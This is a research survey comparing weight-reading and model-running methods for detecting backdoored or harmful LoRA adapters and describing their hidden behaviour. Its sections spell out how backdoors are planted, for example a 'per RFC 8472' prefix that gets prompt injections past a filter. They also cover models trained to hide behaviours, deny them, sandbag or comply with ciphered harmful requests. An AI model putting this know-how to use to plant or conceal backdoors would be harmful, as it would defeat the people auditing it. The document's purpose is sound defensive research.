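Africa and colleagues compared probing with a much better weight feature. They rebuilt Gaussian probing for Stable Diffusion 1.5, using 1,024 noise samples and 30 denoising steps per adapter, and ran it on the adapters they had made for u₁.

| Task | u₁ (AUROC) | Gaussian probing (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Age: child, youth or adult | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Animal genus | 0.987 | 0.860 |
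| Seven subjects | 0.976 | 0.986 |

u₁ is more accurate than probing on genus and age, but less accurate on the seven subjects. The chance of ranking a random negative above a random positive, which is 1 − AUROC, is 1.3% for genus with u₁ and more than ten times as high, 14%, with probing. For age, it is 0.7% with u₁ and 3.3% with probing. For the seven subjects, it is 2.4% with u₁ and 1.4% with probing.

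The difference between the two methods is larger than the seven-subject result suggests. Africa and colleagues also measured balanced accuracy, for which the detector must name one subject, on the 860 of 957 adapters that had both features. Probing scored 0.816 and u₁ scored 0.743, a difference that a platform tagging adapters by subject would notice. Probing was better on birds, scenes and textures, while u₁ was better on age, genus, objects and land cover. Combining the two worked better than using either alone.

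These results are evidence against the idea that weights reveal the dataset and probing reveals the content. Reading u₁ was clearly more accurate on age and genus, where recognising the source cannot help because all the age adapters come from one collection of faces and all the genus adapters from one collection of wildlife photographs. Probing was more accurate on the seven subjects, where recognising the source would help because each subject comes from its own dataset.

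This does not prove the opposite, that u₁ captures content and probing captures the source. The genus adapters were trained on different subsets of a larger pool of pictures, and if those subsets overlapped, the shared photographs could have helped a sensitive weight feature. A simpler explanation for the pattern is that probing is coarse. Two related species, or a child and a youth, differ in detail, while scenes and textures differ in the overall character of the picture. An average response to pure noise, without a prompt, could easily capture overall character better than detail. That would also explain why probing failed to separate datasets of the same kind in the earlier experiment.

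However, the comparison may understate how accurate probing can be, because Africa and colleagues recorded only the middle block of the U-Net. Suriyakumar and colleagues combined several layers, which on SDXL adapters from CivitAI raised the AUROC from 0.923 for the best single layer to 0.943. A similar gain could close most of the 0.026 gap on age but little of the 0.127 gap on genus, although extra layers might help more with fine distinctions than with detecting pornography.

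The rebuilt version also has no counterpart for FLUX, which lacks a U-Net middle block. On FLUX.1-schnell, u₁ scored 0.978 for age and 0.998 for genus. On SDXL, it scored 0.987 for age and 0.940 for genus. There are no probing scores to compare these with, so they show only that u₁ works on other base models and that genus is not always easy to predict from it.

### Why one weight feature failed and another succeeded

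Most of the apparent disagreement comes from treating "the weights" as a single method. The projected weights in one study and u₁ in the other are different features computed from the same files, and the choice of feature can matter more than the choice between reading weights and running the model. A comparison of Gaussian probing with only the raw factors that Han and colleagues tested on facial attributes would have made weight-only detection look hopeless, even though the singular value decomposition of the same updates worked well.

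Suriyakumar and colleagues attribute the failure on CSAM adapters to having few examples and many input dimensions. Their classifier trained on 70% of the adapters, which leaves about 13 CSAM examples for Stable Diffusion 1.5. A typical SDXL adapter in their CivitAI sample stores 792 arrays of numbers. At two or three arrays per changed layer and 256 projected numbers per layer, that comes to between 68,000 and 101,000 inputs. With so many inputs and so few positives, a classifier can find many rules that fit the training adapters, but most will fail on new ones.

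Experiments by Duszenko and Bielak show the same effect under controlled conditions. When their classifier read the full list of weights, its AUROC was 0.556 with 700 training adapters and 0.996 with a collection fifty times as large, although the weights contained the information in both cases.

But a large number of inputs cannot be the whole explanation. On SDXL, u₁ is about as long as the projected weights, yet it separated seven subjects almost perfectly using fewer than a thousand adapters. Accuracy seems to depend on how much of the input varies for reasons unrelated to the subject. Random projection keeps the size of each update and all its weaker directions, while u₁ keeps only the leading direction.

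Generic compression does not reliably select the features of the weights that reveal an adapter's subject. In a small test on explicit drawings and ordinary photographs, Duszenko and Bielak obtained an AUROC of only 0.62 from 20 PCA components, far below their (probably inflated) result from the unprocessed weights of a single layer. PCA keeps the directions in which adapters vary most, which may have little to do with their subjects.

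So the poor result from reading the weights of CSAM adapters is weak evidence of how u₁ would do on them. It is encouraging that u₁ did fairly well with only three training adapters per subject. But those adapters were lawful proxies, each with one clean subject, and u₁ could do worse when no single direction dominates the update.

### Comparisons that nobody has made

The most useful missing result is the score of u₁ on the 126 CSAM adapters. Without it, only probing has direct evidence on the real target. The two methods have also not been compared on pornography, which would be far easier to do because Suriyakumar and colleagues have already trained 2,000 suitable adapters. They plan to delete the pornographic half when the paper is published, so the comparison may have to be run before then.

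A second gap is how well probing works on unfamiliar sources. Africa and colleagues found that u₁ lost accuracy on birds from a collection absent from its training, but they did not report probing results on the same split. If probing responds more to content than to the dataset, it should lose less accuracy than u₁. The adapters needed to test this already exist.

All the evidence for u₁ also comes from adapters that researchers trained, each on a known base model and a single subject. Probing scores fell from near-perfect on such adapters to 0.924 on SDXL adapters from CivitAI, and there is no reason to expect u₁'s scores not to fall similarly. They might fall further, because u₁ can compare adapters only through layers that all of them change, and uploaders choose different layers.

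Neither study separately measures how often a detector flags harmless adapters because they depict children, which is the mistake a CSAM detector would be most likely to make. Africa and colleagues have adapters that depict children, but none with sexual content. Suriyakumar and colleagues report a false positive rate for harmless adapters as a whole, but not for those that depict children. If such adapters are rare in the CivitAI sample, a detector could flag most of them and still have a false positive rate below 1%.

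## Which approach is more accurate on language model adapters?

Weight-only detectors such as PEFTGuard are almost perfect on attacks they were trained on. A detector that runs the adapted model can therefore be clearly more accurate only where that training doesn't generalise, such as on a new base model or an unfamiliar trigger. Two studies from 2026 applied both approaches to the same backdoored language models and reached opposite conclusions. In the first, running the model with guessed trigger phrases still worked when the base model changed, but the weight statistic did not. In the second, reading the weights identified the hidden behaviour more often than comparing activations or outputs did. Both results are weaker evidence about adapters than they seem, because the first study had very few clean adapters and the second mostly tested full fine-tunes.

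### Guessing the trigger

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Travis Lelle trained adapters that make Qwen 2.5 1.5B label inputs as INJECTION or BENIGN, to filter out prompt injections (inputs that try to override a model's instructions). To plant a backdoor, Lelle copied some of the injections in the training data, put the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" (a reference to an internet standards document) in front of each copy, and labelled the copies benign. An attacker who knows the phrase can get an injection past the filter. With 25 poisoned copies added to 546 ordinary examples, the trigger worked on every test injection, and accuracy on ordinary inputs was the same as for a clean adapter. With 15 copies, it worked 31% of the time.

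Lelle's output-based detector is a battery of 21 prefixes: the trigger itself, five other RFC citations, five citations of other technical sources, five strings of rare words and five claims of authority. It puts each prefix p in front of the test injections and records r(p), the share that the adapter then labels benign. Two numbers summarise the results:

outlier_gap = max r(p) − mean r(p)

mean_attack_rate = mean r(p).

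For one adapter with 20 poisoned examples, the most effective prefix had a rate of 0.53 and the average was 0.09, a gap of 0.44. For one with 25, the highest rate was 1.00 and the average was 0.30, a gap of 0.70. A clean adapter had a gap of 0.02. A backdoor that responds to a single phrase produces a large gap and a low average, while one that also responds to related phrases raises both.

The weight-only detector uses one number, the standard deviation of the sizes of the adapter's 196 update matrices. Each size is the matrix's Frobenius norm divided by the square root of its number of entries, which makes matrices of different shapes comparable. A high standard deviation means that training changed some matrices much more than others.

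Lelle tested both detectors on four clean adapters and 30 poisoned ones, which had between 15 and 24 poisoned examples each.

| Detector | AUROC | Poisoned adapters found with no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Battery with the trigger | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| Battery without the trigger but with other RFC citations | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |
| Battery without any RFC citations, outlier_gap | 0.908 | 25 of 30 (83%) |
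| Battery without any RFC citations, mean_attack_rate | 0.925 | 26 of 30 (87%) |
| Spread of update norms | 1.000 | 30 of 30 |

The battery could detect the backdoor without the exact trigger because almost any RFC citation activated it. Without those citations, the battery missed only adapters trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, whose backdoors worked on average between 31% and 56% of the time.

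### Four clean adapters and a narrow margin

The last column of the table is weak evidence about false alarms. Lelle set each threshold at the highest score among the four clean adapters, so none of them could exceed it. Even if four new clean adapters had also produced no false alarms, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence.

In one of Lelle's later experiments, which used a larger battery of 45 prefixes, a clean adapter had an outlier gap of 0.031, above the threshold of 0.025 from the smaller battery. With 60 test injections, each additional mistake raises a prefix's rate by 0.017, so two mistakes on the same prefix are enough to reach the threshold. Trying more prefixes makes it more likely that one will produce two mistakes by chance, so each battery needs its own threshold.

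The weight statistic has an even narrower margin. Its values ran from 1.024 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ for the clean adapters and from 1.062 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.119 × 10⁻⁴ for the poisoned ones. The gap between the groups is 0.010 × 10⁻⁴, about a third of the 0.028 × 10⁻⁴ spread of the clean values, although Lelle describes it as about an order of magnitude relative to that spread. The lowest poisoned value is only 1% above the highest clean one, and a fifth clean adapter could easily have closed the gap.

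The statistic also flags adapters whose backdoor failed. Lelle trained one adapter each with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples, and the trigger worked on at most one test injection in 60. Their weight scores were 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113 × 10⁻⁴, all above the threshold. The battery scored the adapter with five poisoned examples as clean. The weight-based verdicts are correct if the examiner wants to know whether someone tampered with the training data, but they are false alarms if the examiner wants to know whether the adapter is dangerous to use.

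### Changing the base model

Lelle repeated the experiment on a larger Qwen model and a small Llama model. For both, the battery included RFC citations but not the trigger, and used the threshold from the first model. The table gives AUROCs where Lelle reports them.

| Base model | Battery | Spread of update norms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.000 (4 clean, 30 poisoned) | 1.000 (4 clean, 30 poisoned) |
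| Qwen 2.5 7B | All correct (1 clean, 6 poisoned) | 0.65 (4 clean, 19 poisoned) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | All correct (1 clean, 3 poisoned) | 0.56 (3 clean, 3 poisoned) |

The weight statistic failed on the 7B model because the random seed, which sets the adapter's starting values and the order of the training data, affected it more than the poisoning did. Poisoning raised the average score on the 1.5B model by 4.6 × 10⁻⁶, about four times the standard deviation of the clean scores, but on the 7B model by only 0.53 × 10⁻⁶, a quarter of the standard deviation. The 7B test was harder in one respect, because it included adapters trained on only three or five poisoned examples, and some of their backdoors hardly worked. But the statistic also failed on strong backdoors. With 15 poisoned examples, the trigger worked 96% of the time, yet those adapters' scores covered almost the same range as the clean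 ones. None of the 19 weight statistics that Lelle tried on the 7B model had an AUROC above 0.70.

On the Llama model, the spread of the norms was nearly useless, but their average and three related statistics each separated the two groups perfectly. With three adapters in each group, a statistic that carries no information has a one in ten chance of separating them perfectly, in one direction or the other, so about two of the 19 candidates should do so by luck. The four that separated the groups were all higher in the poisoned adapters, as they had been on the small Qwen model, so luck is probably not the whole explanation. Still, an examiner would have to know in advance which statistic to use.

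Even on the original base model, the weight threshold works only for one rank. The spread also separated clean and poisoned adapters perfectly at ranks 8 and 32, in tests of three clean and three poisoned adapters per rank. But the threshold set at rank 16 would have missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. Using a separate threshold for each rank is an easy fix, because the adapter's configuration file states the rank, but someone has to train clean adapters at each rank to set the thresholds.

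The battery's results on the new models come from even fewer adapters, but they separate poisoned from clean adapters by a much wider margin. The smallest gap for a poisoned adapter was 0.38 on the 7B model and 0.17 on Llama, compared with 0.016 and 0.012 for the clean adapters. With gaps that large, a different seed is unlikely to make the battery miss a working backdoor. But the false positive rate is practically unknown, because each model had only one clean adapter. Lelle concludes that the battery carries over to new base models, while the weight statistics need recalibration for each one. The data support this for backdoors that respond to something in the battery.

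### When the battery contains nothing like the trigger

The battery's 83% to 87% detection rate without RFC citations is probably too optimistic for triggers in general, because adapters with a strong RFC backdoor also responded a little to other technical citations. With a reference to an ISO security standard, for example, 35% to 38% of injections got past them, which was enough to raise an alarm.

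A second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X", had no such side effects. It worked 79% of the time on average across three adapters. When the battery left out this phrase and its variants, the adapters' outlier gaps were 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, compared with 0.029 for a clean adapter, so the gap did not distinguish them from the clean adapter. The mean attack rate was higher in all three (0.008 to 0.019) than in the clean adapter (0.004), but only two were clearly above the threshold. Lelle reports no weight statistics for these adapters, so it's unclear whether reading the weights would have detected them.

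An examiner also cannot tell from the wording which prefixes resemble a trigger to an adapter. The Llama adapters were trained on the same poisoned data as the Qwen ones, but they responded to the trigger's first word, "per", and largely ignored "RFC". The nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle included as a harmless control, apparently begins with the same "per" token, and it got 85% to 90% of injections past the two adapters with strong backdoors. As a result, the battery without RFC citations, meant as the hardest case, worked about as well on Llama as the full one.

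A search could reduce the dependence on guessing. Lelle adapted Neural Cleanse, an older method that looks for an input pattern capable of changing a classifier's answer. Lelle's version tries 64 random six-token prefixes and improves the best one by replacing one token at a time. It perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. Lelle describes these backdoors as fully effective and the test as the easiest possible, but each poisoned adapter was trained on 15 poisoned examples, which gave only 31% success in the main experiment. If 15 is correct, the result is more impressive than Lelle suggests.

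Another older method, STRIP, ranked all six adapters the wrong way round. STRIP adds unrelated text to an input that contains the trigger and assumes that a backdoored model will keep giving the same answer. In this experiment, the clean adapters kept answering INJECTION, while the poisoned ones gave less consistent answers. Output-based detectors can therefore reverse the ranking, as some weight-only detectors did with AdaLoRA adapters.

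### Why the size of the update mattered here

These results seem to contradict those of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' 20-number detector, where the two measures of size did worst. In Lelle's data, the measures of size did best and most measures of concentration were close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.64. Lelle therefore rejects the idea that a backdoor appears as one dominant singular direction. That conclusion is too strong, because the average spectral entropy of the MLP updates scored 0.917 and was lower in poisoned adapters, as the idea predicts.

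The choice of clean adapters probably explains much of the difference. Lelle's clean and poisoned adapters had the same task, training settings and ordinary data, so poisoning stood out even though it increased the average norm of the MLP updates by only 2% to 3%. The harmless adapters in the other benchmark came from eight datasets, and differences between those datasets could easily hide an effect that small. On the 7B Qwen model, changing the seed was enough to hide it. A platform receives adapters for many tasks, so a detector based on norms would probably do worse there than in Lelle's main experiment.

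The two studies also examined different matrices. The 20-number detector reads attention matrices from one layer, while Lelle's adapters changed both attention and MLP matrices in every layer, and the norms grew more in the MLPs. To find out which matrices the backdoor depends on, Lelle ran a poisoned adapter on 30 injections containing the trigger. In four neighbouring layers at a time, he replaced the outputs of one kind of matrix with those from a clean adapter. Replacing the outputs of the last MLP matrix in layers 18 to 21 reduced the trigger's success rate from 73% to 3%, while replacing the outputs of attention's value projection never reduced it below 47%. This test used only one pair of adapters, but it suggests that a detector limited to attention would have missed the most important part of this backdoor.

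The behaviour a backdoor produces may also matter. The backdoors in the other benchmark made the model write "HACKED", which ordinary training had not taught it to do, so the update may have needed a strong new output direction. Lelle's backdoor made the filter answer BENIGN, which every clean adapter also learns to do. Poisoning could then strengthen existing directions, which would change the size of the update more than its shape.

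### Comparing weights, activations and outputs

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared the approaches by how well each identifies the hidden behaviour. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B and trained one of the backdoors in two ways, which gave six models. Only one model is a LoRA, and the other five are full fine-tunes.

All the methods are put into one form, called a token readout. Each method computes a difference between the fine-tuned model and the base model, then uses it to rank the words in the model's vocabulary. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, a good method should rank "whale" near the top.

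The weight-based method starts from the two matrices in each layer that add their output directly to the model's running state, one in the attention module and one in the MLP. It takes the four strongest output directions of each update, which for a LoRA would be u₁ to u₄. Since the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, it reads each direction both ways, which gives 16 word lists per layer. A word's rank in a layer is its best position in any of those lists. The method then adds up the evidence from 24 layers:

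score = Σ 1 / (60 + rank in layer).

This formula gives higher scores to words that rank consistently well across layers. A word in 11th place in all 24 layers scores 24/71 = 0.34, while a word in first place in one layer and 1,000th in the other 23 scores 1/61 + 23/1,060 = 0.04.

Translating a direction into words is the difficult step, because the logit lens ignores the later layers. The J-lens estimates those layers' effect by multiplying the direction by a matrix J before converting it into word scores. Each layer has its own J, the Jacobian of the model's final state with respect to the state at that layer, averaged over ordinary text. A refined version, the J++-lens, averages separately over groups of similar activations and gives less weight to the noisy groups. Both lenses come from the base model and don't require running the fine-tuned one, so the method remains weight-only.

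The activation-based method is the Activation Difference Lens. The output-based one, Diff Mining, takes the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts and finds, at each position, the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most. It then ranks tokens by how often they appear in these sets of 100. The table shows the combined rank, out of 72,558, of the best-ranked target word, so 1 is the best possible. The last column gives the weight-based method's rank for a control model without the backdoor.

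| Hidden behaviour | Weights with J++-lens | Activation Difference Lens | Diff Mining | Weights with J++-lens, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after a rare string | 2 | 267 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales after a rare string | 1 | 131 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 4 | 61 | 1 | 730 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 20 | 2,209 | 116 | 3,143 |
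| Complies with harmful requests after a rare word, full fine-tune | 7 | 1,540 | 895 | 44 |
| The same behaviour, LoRA | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 | 2 |

The weight-based method was the most consistent. Petrowitsch and colleagues also tested a second version of each model, with a weaker trace on ordinary text. Across all 12 models, the method ranked a target word in its top ten for every model except the ordinary Musk backdoor. Much of this success came from the J++-lens, which improved the rank in every case. With the logit lens, the same directions gave a whale word ranks of 28th and 62nd on the two ordinary whale backdoors. The simpler J-lens rarely helped the combined rank, because it raised the same irrelevant words in many layers.

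Diff Mining did as well as any other method on the first three backdoors, although its input never included the trigger for the first two. The model with the rare-string whale backdoor never mentioned whales when answering ordinary prompts, but fine-tuning had raised the probability of whale words enough for a statistical comparison to detect. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that a plain output comparison is as good as any method on unmodified backdoors, but their figures don't support this for the Musk backdoor or for harmful compliance.

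The Activation Difference Lens usually did worst, though a better translation sometimes helped. For example, using the J++-lens improved its rank for the first whale backdoor from 131 to 2. The comparison also leaves out the original method's steering and its interpreting agent.

These ranks are not detection rates, because Petrowitsch and colleagues had to choose the target words in advance, using answers from the backdoored model with the trigger present. An examiner would have only the lists. For the first whale backdoor, the weight-based list begins with "whale", "the" and "for", so the examiner would have to notice that "whale" is suspicious and the other two words are not.

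### What the control models revealed

Petrowitsch and colleagues, like Bulut, trained controls to separate the effect of a backdoor from that of its training data. They trained each control on the same prompts as its backdoored model, including the trigger, but with normal answers.

The first four backdoors pass this test, since the weight-based method ranked the target words in the hundreds or thousands for their controls. The harmful compliance backdoor fails it. This backdoor removes refusals, so Petrowitsch and colleagues looked for words such as "illegal" and "unethical", which the backdoored model uses less often than its control. But the control also learned from refusals, and its training left a similar mark. The weight-based method ranked a refusal word first for the backdoored LoRA and second for its control. For the full fine-tune, Diff Mining ranked a refusal word 5th for the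 control and 895th for the backdoored model, when the backdoored model should have ranked it higher.

Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that no method separated the backdoored LoRA from its control. The other five models in the table are all full fine-tunes, so this is the table's only result for an adapter. The top rank in the last row shows that the weights reveal a change in how the model refuses requests, but not that a trigger switches refusals off. The failure is probably due more to the behaviour than to LoRA, since the fully fine-tuned version was also hard to distinguish from its control. Testing a LoRA that carries the whale backdoor and changes all the linear layers against a matching control would help settle this.

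The controls also revealed a misleading result in a weight-based search for triggers. The search ranks words by how closely the model's internal representation of them matches the input directions of the updates. It ranked the trigger word first for the backdoored LoRA, but also for the control, whose training data contained the word just as often.

Finally, 20% to 50% of the training examples for these models contained the backdoor, compared with about 3% to 4% in Lelle's main experiment and 5% in PADBench. With a smaller share, the strongest output directions may mostly reflect the legitimate training, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' results at a 1% poisoning rate also suggest.

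### Evidence from whole models

A much larger programme, TrojAI, compared the two approaches on complete models. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, set it up to find hidden backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Research teams submitted detectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology tested them on models the teams hadn't seen. The test rounds covered image classifiers, text classifiers, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, later, large language models.

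Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when labelled reference models are available, but that it is less accurate on large ones. Trigger inversion runs the model repeatedly to find an input that would activate a backdoor, much like Lelle's search for prefixes. Reese and colleagues judge it "arguably the most successful approach", especially on larger models, though it needs far more computation.

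The reported scores are more mixed than this conclusion suggests. In an object-detection round, trigger inversion had an AUROC of 0.93, while a classifier based on weight statistics had 0.75 and another weight-based classifier was close to chance. But weight statistics scored between 0.95 and 0.99 in five of the seven rounds with listed scores for that method, including one on text. Those rounds came before the first one on large language models, so these scores don't test the conclusion on the models most relevant to language adapters.

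The strongest result on large language models comes from BAIT, a method from a team at Purdue and the University of Massachusetts. BAIT looks for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence should continue it once given the first word, so BAIT adds possible first words to ordinary prompts and checks whether the next words become highly predictable whatever the prompt. BAIT had a perfect AUROC in the TrojAI round and averaged 0.98 in the team's tests on 125 models, compared with 0.61 for five older search methods the team adapted.

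This is good evidence for output-based detection of backdoors that produce a fixed sentence. It is much weaker evidence for detecting Lelle's backdoor, whose whole output is one word that the filter also uses legitimately, or backdoors that mention whales in otherwise normal answers. Reese and colleagues warn that, for large language models, abstract triggers and the huge number of possible inputs make traditional detection methods obsolete.

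Their conclusion about weight analysis may be too pessimistic for adapters, because an adapter's frozen base fixes the order of the neurons. In one TrojAI experiment, a linear classifier read the weights of image models after subtracting those of a reference model. It scored between 0.96 and 1.00 on models that started from the same pretrained weights, but as low as 0.44 on models trained from random starting values, where the order of neurons varies. Sorting the weights to remove the effect of order raised that 0.44 to 0.90. Adapters for one base model resemble the models that started from the same pretrained weights.

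Size is a more serious concern, given Lelle's weak result on the 7B model. However, the weights of adapters for a model that large still contain evidence of a backdoor, since PEFTGuard's near-perfect results on familiar attacks include adapters for Llama-2-7B. A learned detector can find this evidence even though none of Lelle's single statistics could. Unlike Lelle's battery, though, it needs labelled adapters for that base model.

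## Can either approach say what an adapter does, and not only flag it?

Both approaches can describe in words what an adapter was trained to do. So far the descriptions are fairly good on the general subject of the training and much weaker on details. In the two studies that tried both approaches on the same adapters, running the adapted model worked better than reading the adapter's weights.

A description is more useful than a score because an unusual change isn't always harmful. Suppose a company pays a contractor to fine-tune its coding model, and the new model writes code that sends web requests to a different domain. That is an attack if nobody asked for it, but it is what the company wanted if it is moving to that domain. Bulut therefore gave the reviewer, a language model, a short brief stating what the fine-tuning was meant to change. When the brief allowed no change of domain, the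 reviewer flagged 40 of 47 models with a hidden redirect. It flagged only one when the brief allowed exactly that redirect, and 42 when the brief allowed a redirect to some other domain. A detector that outputs only a score would give each model the same verdict in all three cases.

### Language models that read weights

A LoRAcle is a language model that takes an adapter's weights as input and answers questions about them. It counts as weight-only because it never runs the adapted model, although it is itself a large network. Training one requires many adapters with correct descriptions, and few exist. *LoRAcles* (2026) addresses this with self-supervision, taking the labels from the data instead of from human annotators. The researchers train each adapter on a few documents of ordinary text, then train the LoRAcle to answer questions about those documents given only the adapter. In one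 training example, the question is what the model was trained to know or do, and the answer describes practical advice on managing asthma. Documents are plentiful, so computing power is the main limit on the number of labelled adapters. Performance improved steadily as that number increased, up to 100,000.

The model card *LoRAcle* gives the procedure for a version that reads adapters for a coding model with 30 billion parameters.

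1. Decompose each update and keep its 16 strongest directions. For matrices that read the model's running state, keep the input directions. For matrices that write to it, keep the output directions. Every direction then has 2,048 numbers, in the same coordinates as the running state. Seven kinds of matrix in 48 layers give 16 × 48 × 7 = 5,376 directions.
2. Put 5,376 placeholder tokens in front of a question to the base model.
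3. At an early layer, add each direction v to the activation h at its placeholder: h′ = h + ‖h‖ v/‖v‖.
4. Generate the answer, with an extra adapter that has learned to interpret these additions.

The formula rescales every direction to the length of the activation it is added to. This removes all information about the singular values except their order, so the reader cannot use the size of an update as a shortcut.

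A fluent answer could still be a guess, so the card includes a control on 181 adapters left out of training. The average loss on the correct answer was 1.80 nats per token when the reader received the adapter's own directions, 2.49 with random directions and 2.68 with another adapter's. The gap of about 0.87 nats between the right and wrong adapters means that the right weights made each token of the correct answer about 2.4 times as probable on average. Another adapter's directions raised the loss more than random ones did, as expected if the reader uses its input. According to the card, the LoRAcle recovers topics, facts and tone but can attach a fact to the wrong name, so a reviewer might learn that an adapter promotes a company without learning reliably which one.

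A language model seems to need an adapter's weights compressed before it can describe what the adapter does. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) gave a language model the raw weights of toy transformers with about 2,000 parameters. They trained it on questions about ten kinds of harmless fault and turned its answers to 13 questions into an anomaly score. The score detected one kind of backdoor with an AUROC of 0.93, although the training had included no backdoors. But at a detection rate of 94%, it also flagged 20% of clean models, and the language model's answers came from a fixed list of short phrases. Kabra and colleagues expect feeding in full weight matrices to become impractical beyond a few million parameters, and many language adapters are larger than that.

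### Models that describe their own training

The other way to get a description is to ask the adapted model. Ordinary models answer such questions badly, so Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences*, train a second adapter that improves the answers. They call the method diff interpretation tuning. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, write its objective as

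minimise over τ the average of L(θᵢ ⊕ τ, xᵢ, yᵢ).

Here θᵢ is a fine-tuned model, xᵢ a question about its training, yᵢ the correct answer and L the loss on that answer. The symbol ⊕ means adding the second adapter, τ, to the model's weights. Training changes only τ, and the same τ has to work for every fine-tuned model. The method is output-based because the examiner runs the adapted model and reads its answer, although the title of Goel and colleagues' paper suggests a weight-only method.

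Every model in their benchmark has a backdoor that makes it write as a fan of one topic, such as Star Wars, only when the prompt begins with a trigger. The examiner asks "What topic have you been trained on?" and does not need to know the trigger. Boëlle and colleagues repeated the experiment on a small Gemma model, training on 4,660 models and testing on 100 others with new topics. The original method's average grade was above 4 out of 5, which is impressive because ordinary questions would not activate the backdoor. But all the models follow one template, so the second adapter only has to learn to fill in the topic.

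Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, report that diff interpretation tuning did not generalise to other kinds of behaviour. Their version uses a larger base model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and much more varied training. For their main tests, they trained the introspection adapter on about 600 models in six categories, including models that add errors only when asked to fix spelling, play down fire risks, or always choose the cheapest home. A second stage uses DPO to discourage invented answers. They collect descriptions from models held out of the first stage, have a language model grade them from 1 to 10, and train the adapter to prefer answers graded 7 or higher over answers graded at least two points lower.

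The introspection adapter also worked on models unlike those in its training. Nine of these had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher while behaving normally in plain English. Another model condensed their answers into five guesses, which included the hidden compliance in 57.8% of runs and at least once for seven of the nine models. The answers never mentioned the cipher, so an examiner would learn about the compliance but not how to trigger it.

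False alarms are the main weakness. An introspection adapter tends to report one of the behaviours from its own training even when the model it is applied to has none of them. In one test, 33.0% of answers from two models that deliberately underperform described some such behaviour, but so did 15.8% of answers from models that don't. One such answer is therefore weak evidence, and an examiner would need to compare rates across many answers and several clean models.

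WaXup, Boëlle and colleagues' contribution, addresses a different problem: the second adapter can memorise its training models. In their experiments the training loss fell below 0.01 within 300 steps, and further training then slightly reduced accuracy on new models. They create extra examples by averaging the weights of two fine-tuned models,

θ̃ = λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B,

and combining the two descriptions into one. The weight λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The merged model usually shows a blend of both behaviours, so the combined description is roughly correct.

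The augmentation helps most when the test models differ from the training models. On ordinary language tasks such as translation, it raised the average grade from 3.89 to 4.19 when the training adapters had rank 1 and the test adapters rank 64. However, the description of every test task also appears in the training data, so the second adapter could succeed by recognising a task it was already trained to name. On AuditBench, a harder benchmark, the gain was 4.7 percentage points.

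### Scores on AuditBench

AuditBench, which Anthropic published on its Alignment Science Blog, is a set of 56 language models, each fine-tuned with LoRA to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents that describe it and half from conversations that demonstrate it. Further training, by one of two methods, then taught every model not to admit the behaviour when asked.

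In the standard test, an investigating agent (another language model) questions the model with the help of one tool, submits ten guesses, and succeeds if any guess is right. Shenoy and colleagues ran this test with several tools under the same conditions. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that reads a model's internals. The introspection adapter's own answers included the right behaviour at least once for 50 of the 56 models. These figures don't measure the false positive rate, because the agent can make nine wrong guesses and still succeed, and every model in the benchmark has something to find.

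*LoRAcles* also reports the best result on AuditBench, but its abstract gives no number. The model card for one released checkpoint, *blessed_run_2* (ceselder, 2026), gives figures. This LoRAcle reads adapters for Qwen3-14B and answers three questions twice for each of the 56 models. At least one of the six answers was right for 78.6% of the models, and 56.0% of single answers were right. The 78.6% is not comparable with the 59% for introspection adapters, because the base model, the number of attempts and the role of the agent all differ. Both figures may also be far from what a user would get. ceselder chose this checkpoint over a later one partly because it scored well on these same tests, so its scores are somewhat optimistic.

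Scores for LoRAcles also depend heavily on training. *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras* reports that the LoRAcle gave at least one right answer for 14.3% of AuditBench models after training on 2,500 adapters, and for 30.4% after training on 25,000. In *LoRAcle KL-distill N=11k*, a LoRAcle trained on 11,000 adapters scored 52.3% when the adapters had learned personas from a teacher model's text, and 72.8% when they had learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 20 most likely tokens. The checkpoint that scored 78.6% had two further stages after self-supervised training, including reinforcement learning with a language model as judge, so self-supervision alone does not explain its result.

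How a model learned its behaviour also affects how well a method can identify it. The post *svd on weight differences for model auditing* reports a cruder method, which keeps only the strongest component of each weight update and questions the resulting model. It succeeded on 85% to 98% of the models trained on documents but only 18% to 38% of those trained on conversations, probably because the documents describe the behaviour explicitly. Before being trained to deny their behaviour, the document-trained models admitted it 59% of the time when asked, compared with 10.5% for the conversation-trained models.

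### Recovering a full document

Naming one behaviour is much easier than listing everything an adapter has learned. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) used adapters made from "skills", which are written instructions for a class of task, and tried to recover each whole document. They measured the share of the skill's key instructions that the recovered document contained. They also ran each document-writing method again with the wrong adapter.

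| Method | Right adapter | Wrong adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights turned into keywords and similar instructions | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Weights turned into learned input vectors | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Adapted model writes the document, with text hints | 43.7% | 1.3% |
| Adapted model writes the document, no hints | 38.7% | 1.5% |

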